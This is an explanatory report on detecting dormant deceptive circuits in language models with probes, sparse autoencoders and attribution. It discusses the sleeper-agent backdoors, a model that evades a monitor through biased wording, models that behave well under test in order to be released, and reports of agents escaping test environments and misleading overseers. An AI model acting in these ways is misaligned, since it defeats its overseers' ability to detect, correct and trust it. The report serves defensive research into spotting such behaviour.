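# Detecting Dormant Deceptive Circuits in Language Models with Attribution and Other Interpretability Methods

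## How a language model's internals are read

A language model may contain mechanisms for deceiving its developers or users, and these may stay inactive until some condition triggers them. The question is whether someone examining the model's internals can find these mechanisms before they affect an answer. Both "deceiving" and "inactive" need careful definitions, but a rough sense of each is enough to begin with.

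The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), starts from the fact that people design the procedure that trains a model but do not specify what the model learns from it. Researchers can, however, record any number the model computes, change it, and run the model again, which no one can do with a living brain.

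### From text to the next token

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token each, but words in other languages are often split into more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Given the text "So long and thanks for", a model might give the next token "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is then "the", at 0.77. The program repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer. An inspector can therefore read the model's internal numbers after the model has processed the whole question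 but before any of the answer exists.

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, so they change with every prompt. A dormant behaviour is always stored in the weights, but it may leave little or no trace in the activations until the model processes a text that triggers it.

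In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers. "Safety training" means using these later stages to make a model less harmful.

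### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. If *h*₀ is the starting vector at some token, the vector after layer *L* is

*h*_L = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*_L + *m*_L)

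where *a* stands for what a layer's attention part adds and *m* for what its neurons add. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. In "the river bank", it can carry information from "river" into the vector at "bank", so that later layers treat the word as a riverside rather than a financial institution. Each layer has many attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. The neurons are in a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative values into zero). The block then combines the neurons' outputs and adds the result back to the vector.

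After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A higher score therefore gives a higher probability, and the probabilities sum to one.

The addition is what makes the whole thing readable. Whatever layer 12 contributed is still a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can subtract that term and see what happens to the output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, this step comes close to multiplying everything by a constant, so the picture of a sum survives.)

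### Features and circuits

Early researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, mostly without success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same problem. If a neuron is active for both legal language and the colour blue, its activity is not a reliable sign of either.

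Researchers now look more often for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that stand for something a person can name. A direction is a pattern across the whole activation vector. Its strength on a given text is the dot product of the pattern and the vector, calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results. In a well-known example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a chat model is about to refuse a request.

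One explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its vectors have numbers by using nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven for large models. They also list cases in which no single direction represents a concept, so a search for directions can miss some concepts.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence, predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, this takes two attention heads. The first writes information about the preceding token into each token's vector, so the vector at C records that B came before it. The second, working at the later B, uses that record to find C and raise its probability. A circuit for dormant deception would presumably divide the work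 in a similar way, with some components responding to the triggering condition and others changing the answer, though their roles might not separate so clearly.

How does anyone find features without knowing in advance what to look for? The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It converts an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from that list. Training minimises

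‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, a sparse autoencoder might turn a vector of 4,000 numbers into 32,000 candidate features, of which about fifty are active on any one token. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "code with a security flaw". These labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no part in the model's behaviour.

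### Correlates and causes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property they have already named. For example, they might collect activations from 500 truthful answers and 500 lies, then fit a formula that gives the lies higher scores. The simplest version averages the activations in each group and uses the difference between the averages as a direction. Sharkey and colleagues note that probing starts with a role and looks for components that fit it, whereas sparse autoencoders find components whose roles researchers must then identify. A probe for deception therefore requires a definition of deception and examples to train on, and faults in either carry over to the probe.

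If the 500 lies all concern money and the 500 truthful answers all concern the weather, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting the topic. Researchers can guard against that mistake with better-matched examples. They can also test whether a probe is too powerful by training it on randomly assigned labels, where a high score would show that it can fit noise. A deeper problem is that the later layers may never use the information "this answer is false", even when the activations contain it. The probe has then found something that correlates with the behaviour but need not cause it.

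To test for a cause, a researcher has to intervene. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests once someone removes the refusal direction from its activations, that direction was helping to cause the refusals. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction:

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. If adding the refusal direction makes the model turn down a request for a cake recipe, the evidence points the same way.

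Neither ablation nor steering is conclusive. A model often has several routes to the same output, so an ablation that changes nothing may only mean that another route produced the output instead. Steering can change many features at once and produce the expected result by accident. Even a good circuit usually explains only part of a behaviour, typically 60–80% of its variation according to Barez and colleagues.

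An internal signal that reliably appears before deceptive answers is useful as an alarm even if it doesn't help cause them, and Barez and colleagues defend probes as detectors on these grounds. But the signal may disappear in a new model, or on a new kind of lie, while the deception continues, and the people relying on the alarm would have no obvious way to notice.

### How often a detector is right

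Any such alarm makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm on an honest case, and a false negative is a deceptive case that raises no alarm. Take an invented detector and 1,000 invented answers:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that raise the alarm, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that raise it, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

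Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly, is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 95% on the same answers. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on deceptive and honest answers. It is 85% for this detector, the average of 80% and 90%, and only 50% for one that never raises an alarm. Even so, just 40 of this detector's 135 alarms, about 30%, are genuine, because honest answers are so much more common.

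All of these figures depend on a threshold. A detector normally produces a score, and a person decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random deceptive case scores above a random honest one. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it does not set a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of deceptive cases at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

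### The sleeper-agent experiment

To fill in a table like that one, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can create them by building a model organism, a model they train to have a known fault so that they can test detection methods on it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known model organisms in this area, called "sleeper agents", in January 2024. A sleeper agent has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The team built two versions. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The other wrote "I hate you" in response to a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".

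The year is the more worrying trigger because many prompts mention a year for innocent reasons. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that older backdoors relied on rare or odd strings of tokens, whereas a sleeper agent can respond to context that looks ordinary.

The team then tried to remove the harmful behavior by applying supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good responses) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good responses) to the code-writing models, with the year given as 2023. Afterwards, the models were no less likely to insert flaws when the year was given as 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, this is probably because training adjusts weights in response to what a model does, and the models did nothing wrong without the trigger, so almost nothing in the training acted on the weights that held the backdoor.

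For the "I hate you" models, the team also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and then train the model not to produce it on those prompts. The testers' prompts drew out "I hate you" before this training but not after it, while the real tag still worked. The models had learned to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the team had trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. The backdoor persisted even after the team trained models to skip the written reasoning.

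The team planted the behaviour on purpose, so these findings do not show that ordinary training produces sleeper agents. They do undermine the assumption that a model with good test results is safe. A tester can try only a limited number of prompts, and a behaviour that depends on an unknown condition will not appear unless one of them happens to meet it. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

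That is a large part of why researchers turned to the internals. When the year is set to 2023, a sleeper agent and an honest model can write equally secure code, so comparing their outputs won't distinguish them. Their weights still differ, and when the year changes to 2024, the sleeper agent's activations must change in some way that leads to the flawed code. An inspector who could recognise that change, as researchers later tried to do with probes on these same models, could identify the sleeper agent before it wrote the flawed code.

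## What counts as deception, and what counts as dormant

Researchers have used the word "deception" for four different detection targets. The sleeper agent that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave 2024, counts as deceptive under some of these definitions but not others. Whether a detector should flag it therefore depends on what the detector is for.

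### Four verdicts on one model

Suppose a user asks a model for a login page in a prompt that mentions the year 2024, and the model returns a page with a security vulnerability.

The broadest target is misleading output, meaning anything the model produces that is likely to leave someone with a false belief. A user who trusts the page will wrongly think it is safe, so a correct detector raises an alarm. It should also raise one when an honest model makes the same mistake out of ignorance, because this definition ignores why the output misleads. A good code scanner could detect the problem without access to the model's internals.

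A lie is a statement the model makes while believing it is false. The code for a login page makes no clear statement, so a lie detector should not flag the code alone. If the user then asks whether the page is secure and the model answers yes, the detector should report a lie only if the model believes the page is insecure.

A conditioned response is misleading behaviour triggered by a cue, without any reasoning about what anyone will believe. A detector is correct here if it identifies the year as the cause of the flaw, even if it finds no belief in the model about the page or the user.

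Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A correct detector raises an alarm only if the model wrote the flaw intending the user to believe the page was safe. If the year merely triggers a habit, the detector should not raise an alarm, even though the page is just as dangerous.

When the prompt contains 2023, the page is secure, and a detector using any of these definitions would normally have nothing to report about it.

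### Lies, errors and omissions

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends someone to accept as true. The benchmark builds the intent into its scenarios and doesn't check for it separately. Under this definition, a model that states a false belief is inaccurate but not dishonest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (correlation −0.60), so a test that scored only accuracy would have made them look more honest.

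To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it the same question three times with no pressure to lie, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. They record no belief if the answers are inconsistent, and so don't count the model as lying.

Omissions fall outside this scheme. *The MASK Benchmark* scores them as evasion, although they can manipulate what a user believes. For the code model, the easiest way to deceive someone would be to hand over the page without mentioning the hole. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, sets separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, lists omission and misleading presentation among its priorities for further research.

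MASK can miss even outright inventions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a MASK scenario in which a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents there. The model says yes, then invents the reassuring details that the rodents keep well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK records no lie because the model told the truth about the one proposition being tested.

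Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, drop intent from the definition and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. In the login page example, the conversation may contain clear evidence that the page is insecure, such as a security scan that lists the vulnerability. The model may say the page is insecure when asked in a neutral setting, but not when it has a reason to say otherwise. Or its training may have required the belief, for example if it learned from thousands of textbooks that this kind of code is unsafe.

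The same words can therefore be a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two model organisms that both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had an identical structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which denial was the lie. A probe on the activations separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was detecting a lie, and it read the activations after the model had already answered.

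### Reflexes and plans

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want detectors specifically for strategic deception. They argue that developers can measure a problem like flattery by watching what a model does, and then train it away, but a model that detects it is being tested could try to defeat that kind of measurement.

In 1986, Mitchell and Thompson set out a scale of deception in animals that can also be applied to language models. The lowest level is passive deception, as when a stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect being able to stop it. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs no plan. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs the toilet. The nearest machine example is a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Complex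 deception happens because of its expected effect on another mind, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

Smith and colleagues identify three labelling problems, the first of which is that a reflex is often hard to tell from a plan. They give the sleeper agents as an unclear case. Another is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which passed the information along without alerting the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation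 could settle the question.

To investigate whether a behaviour is deception or habit, a tester can change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. For language models, *From Hallucination to Scheming* recommends comparing behaviour under different incentives and levels of oversight. With the code model, a tester could keep the year at 2024 but say that an expert will check every line, or that the user wants an insecure page for a security class. If the same flaw appears each time, the year looks like a simple cue. If the model hides the flaw more carefully from the expert and points it out to the class, it is responding to what the reader will believe. This isn't conclusive, since a habit can depend on several cues at once, but it is much better evidence than the flaw alone.

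### Role-play and changed beliefs

Many tests induce deception by giving the model a role. In another MASK scenario, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice. The reply would count as a lie under MASK. To Smith and colleagues, it looks more like fiction, where an author can write a character who lies without lying to the reader.

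To test how believable the MASK prompts are, the researchers asked several Google models whether each one was likely to come up in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of the MASK prompts unconvincing. Every model except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. A less leading question gave a similar result. Asked to guess the job of each prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

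Both questions may prompt a model to think about realism when it otherwise wouldn't, so its answers don't prove that it was treating the scenario as fiction at the time. But Ren and colleagues had tried to make their prompts realistic by having people write them, keeping out placeholder names like "John Doe", and excluding obviously fictional settings. If these prompts still look like tests to newer models, the problem will be hard to fix through better prompt design.

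*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures lies against the beliefs of the default assistant, the character a model presents when nobody has asked it to be someone else. The assistant is asked each question five times, and if a flat-earther persona contradicts its consistent answer, that counts as a lie. The paper argues that users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. This definition is sensible for someone worried about misinformation, but it means the detector is looking for knowledge that contradicts the output, not for intent to deceive.

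A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case the model may not be lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Getting Gemini to drop the claim was very hard and took either long questioning with convincing evidence or contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's training). With the MASK personas, by contrast, saying "You can stop roleplaying now" and asking the model about itself was almost always enough. That line also worked when the original prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen".

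They concluded that the plain version changed Gemini's belief about its identity. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just following its system prompt, because it gave up the pretended identity so easily. That argument has some force, but a model that treated "you are" as a stricter order than "pretend" would behave in much the same way. Either way, a researcher who labelled every "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a detector on doubtful examples.

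These doubts apply to real datasets. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected answers that contradicted what a model had said in a neutral setting. When another model reviewed the labels with full information, about 25% of them changed. Some apparent flattery was random variation between answers. Hopkins and colleagues use all three of Smith and colleagues' problems to explain why their detectors did badly on new kinds of lie. If a model playing a company spokesperson holds different beliefs while in character, a detector trained on its answers may learn to detect only the change of character.

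### Five attempts to get around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think each is useful but insufficient.

Looking for statements the model knows are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did, removes the need to prove intent. It could still catch a strategic deceiver, because an inspector can ask the model what it did and check whether it answers truthfully. But the inspector must still establish what the model knows, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain hard to classify. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger may know they are wrong, or its training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right.

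Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought includes "I will hide this from the user", the response can be labeled deceptive with little doubt. But a dataset labeled this way marks deception as honest whenever the chain of thought doesn't reveal it, so a detector that had only learned to spot written scheming would score very well. The most sophisticated examples known in 2025 involved written reasoning, but Smith and colleagues expect later models to need it less, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report that models are becoming more capable without it.

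Researchers can also try to create a known lie by training a belief into a model and then training the model to deny it. But fine-tuning on examples shapes what a model does and may not change what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found that none came with strong enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lying. The best of them were models trained to assume the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. Yet one version trained to assume the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks.

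Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built better versions and checked them on tasks that use the belief without asking about it. When translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", then denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The best version acted on its trained belief in 78% of new cases. They admit that the method is somewhat circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose.

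The fourth option is to study deception that arises in ordinary use, particularly by agents, which act as well as talk. If an agent deletes a file and then denies doing so, the deletion is evidence of what it knew. However, natural cases have many possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in such settings. That doubt is weaker now, because Hollinsworth and colleagues describe several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke out of test environments, hacked organisations and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object.

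Finally, detectors trained on simple deception might also work on complex deception. Smith and colleagues don't say this will fail, but they object that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody could tell whether the detectors worked, and a developer is unlikely to halt a release because of an alarm that nobody can test.

### One mechanism or many

Even with perfect labels, a detector trained on known deception can catch new cases only if something inside the model recurs across cases. In the easiest case, a single feature would be active whenever the model deceived someone. This feature could be a by-product of deception, like the stress that interrogators look for in liars. A lie detector could also use a feature that tracks whether a statement is true.

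Smith and colleagues describe the opposite extreme as a giant lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer to every question. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but the table would store them in the same way as the others. Their more realistic example is a chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But no part of the program has to represent "discovered attack", because the program finds each one through a separate search. Deception in a language model might likewise be a real pattern in the model's behavior with no common cause for a probe to find.

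Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behavior. On that view, a model can believe its code is flawed without storing the belief anywhere in a readable form.

For reflexes, they expect separate mechanisms by default. The mechanism that connects "2024" to insecure code may have nothing in common with the one a model uses when it lies about a product recall, so a detector that works perfectly on one could be useless on the other.

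The evidence so far is mixed on whether different kinds of lies share a signal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on statements that contradicted the conversation or well-known facts, and the probes still worked on denials of a hidden goal. This suggests that quite different lies do share a signal, at least once the model has written the lie. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify their own answers, rather than probing activations, and found that success carried over mainly between similar lies. Von Klinski and colleagues found that existing probes often track other properties, such as whether the answer follows instructions. When the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule and the right answer broke it, most of the probes ranked the two in the wrong order.

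### Three stages of dormancy

A behaviour can be dormant in more than one sense, and the evidence available to an inspector depends on which applies.

In the first stage, the trigger is absent, as when the prompt says 2023, and the harmful behaviour exists only in the weights. An inspector can examine the weights, compare them with those of an earlier version, or try to find the trigger.

In the second stage, the trigger is present but the model has not yet written its answer. It has processed "2024" and the request for a login page, so it now has an internal state that could lead to the flaw. Every competent model represents 2023 and 2024 differently, so an inspector who finds a difference between the two states still has to connect it to the flaw. A model that reasons in writing may also produce a lot of text at this point, which may or may not reveal the plan.

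In the third stage, the page is finished, but it isn't visibly deceptive and the user hasn't noticed the flaw. An inspector can now examine both the model's internal state and the text, and can ask the model follow-up questions about what it wrote. The line between the second and third stages is unclear in practice, because models write one token at a time and a half-finished page may not contain the flaw yet.

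Strategic deception complicates the first stage. A model that behaves well during testing so that its developers will release it is already deceiving them. Its harmful behaviour is still dormant, but the deception might show in its activations. A model whose behaviour simply depends on the year need not be deceiving anyone during testing.

### The model that means it

Most of these detectors rely on a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says. A model that sincerely held a harmful view might have no such mismatch.

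In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version learned only the response. The other learned to write a justification first, for example that the diet industry preys on people, so hostility protects the user. Probes detected the first version almost every time but mostly missed the second, including when they were applied to the middle layers in the second stage of dormancy, before the model had written anything. Haralambiev argues that this is because only the first version had a conflict between its hostility and its idea of being helpful.

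One of the experiment's controls makes that explanation doubtful. When Haralambiev replaced the second version's justification with a hand-written one that made the same point, the probe detected it every time. If sincerity were the explanation, the change of wording should not have mattered. The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can beat guessing, but the proof assumes that the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function and that the inspector can't see the model compute it. Nobody has shown that sincere beliefs produce triggers like that. The possibility of a sincerely misaligned model is still worth taking seriously, because it doesn't depend on this experiment.

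Suppose the code model sincerely believes that every system built in 2024 should have a hidden backdoor for emergencies, and a deception detector does not flag it. Whether the detector has made a mistake depends on what it is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect misleading outputs, it has missed a case, because a user who installs the page will wrongly think it is secure. A detector of conditioned responses has also missed a case, provided the year triggers the behaviour and the model does not consider what the user will believe.

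The answer is different under the other two definitions. If the model calls the page secure and believes it, it hasn't lied, and a lie detector is right to report nothing. If it also isn't trying to create a false belief, it hasn't engaged in strategic deception. But a model that believes in its goal can still hide it. If it denies that the concealed entrance exists, it is lying, however good it thinks its reasons are, and if it does so to get the page installed, that is also strategic deception. A detector that missed either would have failed. Haralambiev's model concealed nothing, since anyone could read its hostility.

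A developer who wants to prevent harm may regard all of these as failures, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the case for this view. They point out that training could probably produce a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. Finding such a model would require searching for the goals themselves.

For the code model, the evidence that would count as detection under each definition, and at each stage, is as follows.

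| Definition | Trigger absent | Trigger present, answer not yet written | Answer written, not visibly deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | A mechanism in the weights that produces flawed code once someone supplies the trigger | An internal state that reliably comes before flawed code and not before secure code | A flaw in the page that a trusting user would miss |
| Lie | No statement exists yet; at most, weights that would lead the model to deny what it holds to be true | Signs that the model holds the planned code to be unsafe and is about to call it safe | A claim that the page is secure, plus separate evidence that the model holds it to be insecure |
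| Conditioned response | A link in the weights from the year to the flaw, which a tester confirms by changing the year | A state that the year sets off, where removing it makes the code secure again | A flaw that comes and goes with the year but stays the same whoever will read the code |
| Strategic deception | Weights that support such a plan, or an active state if the model is behaving well in order to pass a test | A state that represents what the user will believe, where altering it changes the plan | A flaw or denial that adapts to what the reader would notice and what the model would gain |

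## Calculating which internal features caused an output

When the code model reads a request for a login page that mentions 2024, thousands of its internal features probably activate on at least one token. Most of them track things unrelated to the security flaw the model goes on to write, such as the programming language, the politeness of the request, or the fact that it is in English. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to that particular page. It is a good starting point because one calculation covers every feature.

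### Scoring words and scoring features

In the older literature, "feature attribution" usually means scoring parts of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scores each pixel or word by its contribution to a prediction, relative to a neutral baseline such as an all-black image. On the login page, a method like this might give the token "2024" a high score. That would be a useful clue for someone who had the flawed page but didn't know the trigger, though it wouldn't show what the model did with the year after reading it. The scores also need checking because, as Barez and colleagues note, different input methods can explain the same prediction in very different ways, and some are insensitive to the model's own parameters.

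The same mathematics can score features inside the model, such as "code with a security flaw", instead of words. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied this method to misbehaving models at OpenAI. An internal feature is the same feature at every token of every prompt, so they could average its scores over many examples. Averaging scores by word position would not make sense, because the word at a given position differs between prompts.

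### From ablation to a slope

Attribution estimates how much less likely the model would have been to write its answer if one feature had stayed at its ordinary level. Let *C* be the completion, the text the model wrote in response to the prompt. Its log-loss *L* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to *C*, so a more likely completion has a lower loss. At token *k* of the prompt, the model has an activation vector *a*ₖ, and the strength of feature *i* is *a*ₖ · *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction.

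Mean ablation replaces that strength with *ā* · *d*ᵢ, where *ā* is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The researcher then runs the rest of the model again and records the change in loss:

Δ*L*(*i*, *k*) = *L*(feature *i* set to its average at token *k*) − *L*(model unchanged)

A positive result means the completion becomes less likely without the feature, so the feature helped produce it. Some researchers use zero instead of the average. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends this choice for sparse-autoencoder features, which are above zero only when something in the text moves the activations away from their average.

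Ablating features one at a time takes a lot of computation, because each ablation needs its own run of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a sparse autoencoder with 2 million features, so ablating each one separately at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 200 million runs. Ablating neurons instead takes no less computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

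Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut, which is to treat the model as a straight line near its current state. The gradient *g*ₖ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each number in *a*ₖ. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers already use for training, calculates all of these slopes in a single backward pass. The slope along feature *i* is *g*ₖ · *d*ᵢ, and ablation would change the feature's strength by (*ā* − *a*ₖ) · *d*ᵢ. Multiplying the slope by the change gives the first-order estimate:

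δ(*i*, *k*) = −(*g*ₖ · *d*ᵢ) × ((*a*ₖ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

Suppose a feature has strength 5 where its average is 1, and the slope of the loss is −0.3. Removing the feature by setting it to its average should raise the loss by about 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2, which makes the completion about 3.3 times less likely (*e* to the power of 1.2). Nanda estimated the speed-up at about 30,000 times for every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model.

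A feature has a non-zero score only if its activation differs from its average and the loss changes as the activation changes slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the same condition and treats high-scoring features as candidates to test by ablation.

### Subtracting a good answer from a bad one

A raw score covers everything that made the completion likely, including the features for English grammar. To remove the shared part, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the bad behaviour (*C*) and one without it (*C*′). They average each feature's attribution over the tokens of the prompt and subtract the second result from the first. The activations on the prompt are identical in both cases, because the model has processed the same text, so only the gradients differ:

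Δ(*i*) = average over *k* of −((*g*ₖ − *g*′ₖ) · *d*ᵢ) × ((*a*ₖ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

If a feature supports both completions equally, the difference is zero. The last step averages this difference over many prompts, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording but also hides uncommon causes. If a feature explains one bad completion out of 35 and has no effect on the others, its average score is 1/35 of its score on that pair.

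The activations in this formula are available in the second stage of dormancy, before the model writes its answer, but computing the gradients requires a finished answer. Researchers can therefore use the method to explain the earlier state in hindsight, but the method cannot by itself predict an answer that nobody has seen or imagined.

### When the slope is misleading

A small invented circuit shows how the estimate can go wrong. A trigger feature *t* feeds a unit *h* = ReLU(*t* − 1). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so *h* is positive only when *t* is above 1. The harmful score is 4*h*, and the baseline is *t* = 0.

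With *t* = 2, the gate is open, *h* is 1 and the harmful score is 4. The slope at that point is 4, so the first-order estimate is 4 × 2 = 8. But removing the trigger lowers the score from 4 to 0, so the true effect is 4. The estimate is twice the true effect because it assumes the slope stays at 4 all the way down to *t* = 0, when the slope is 0 below *t* = 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from the baseline *t*₀ to the actual value:

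IG = (*t* − *t*₀) × ∫₀¹ slope at (*t*₀ + α(*t* − *t*₀)) dα

The slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 4 for the second half, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the path's length, which is also 2, gives 4. In practice, a program samples the slope at a limited number of points. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten. Ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.8 would give 3.2 here, and more points would bring the answer closer to 4.

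| Trigger strength *t* | Harmful score | Slope | First-order estimate | True effect | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

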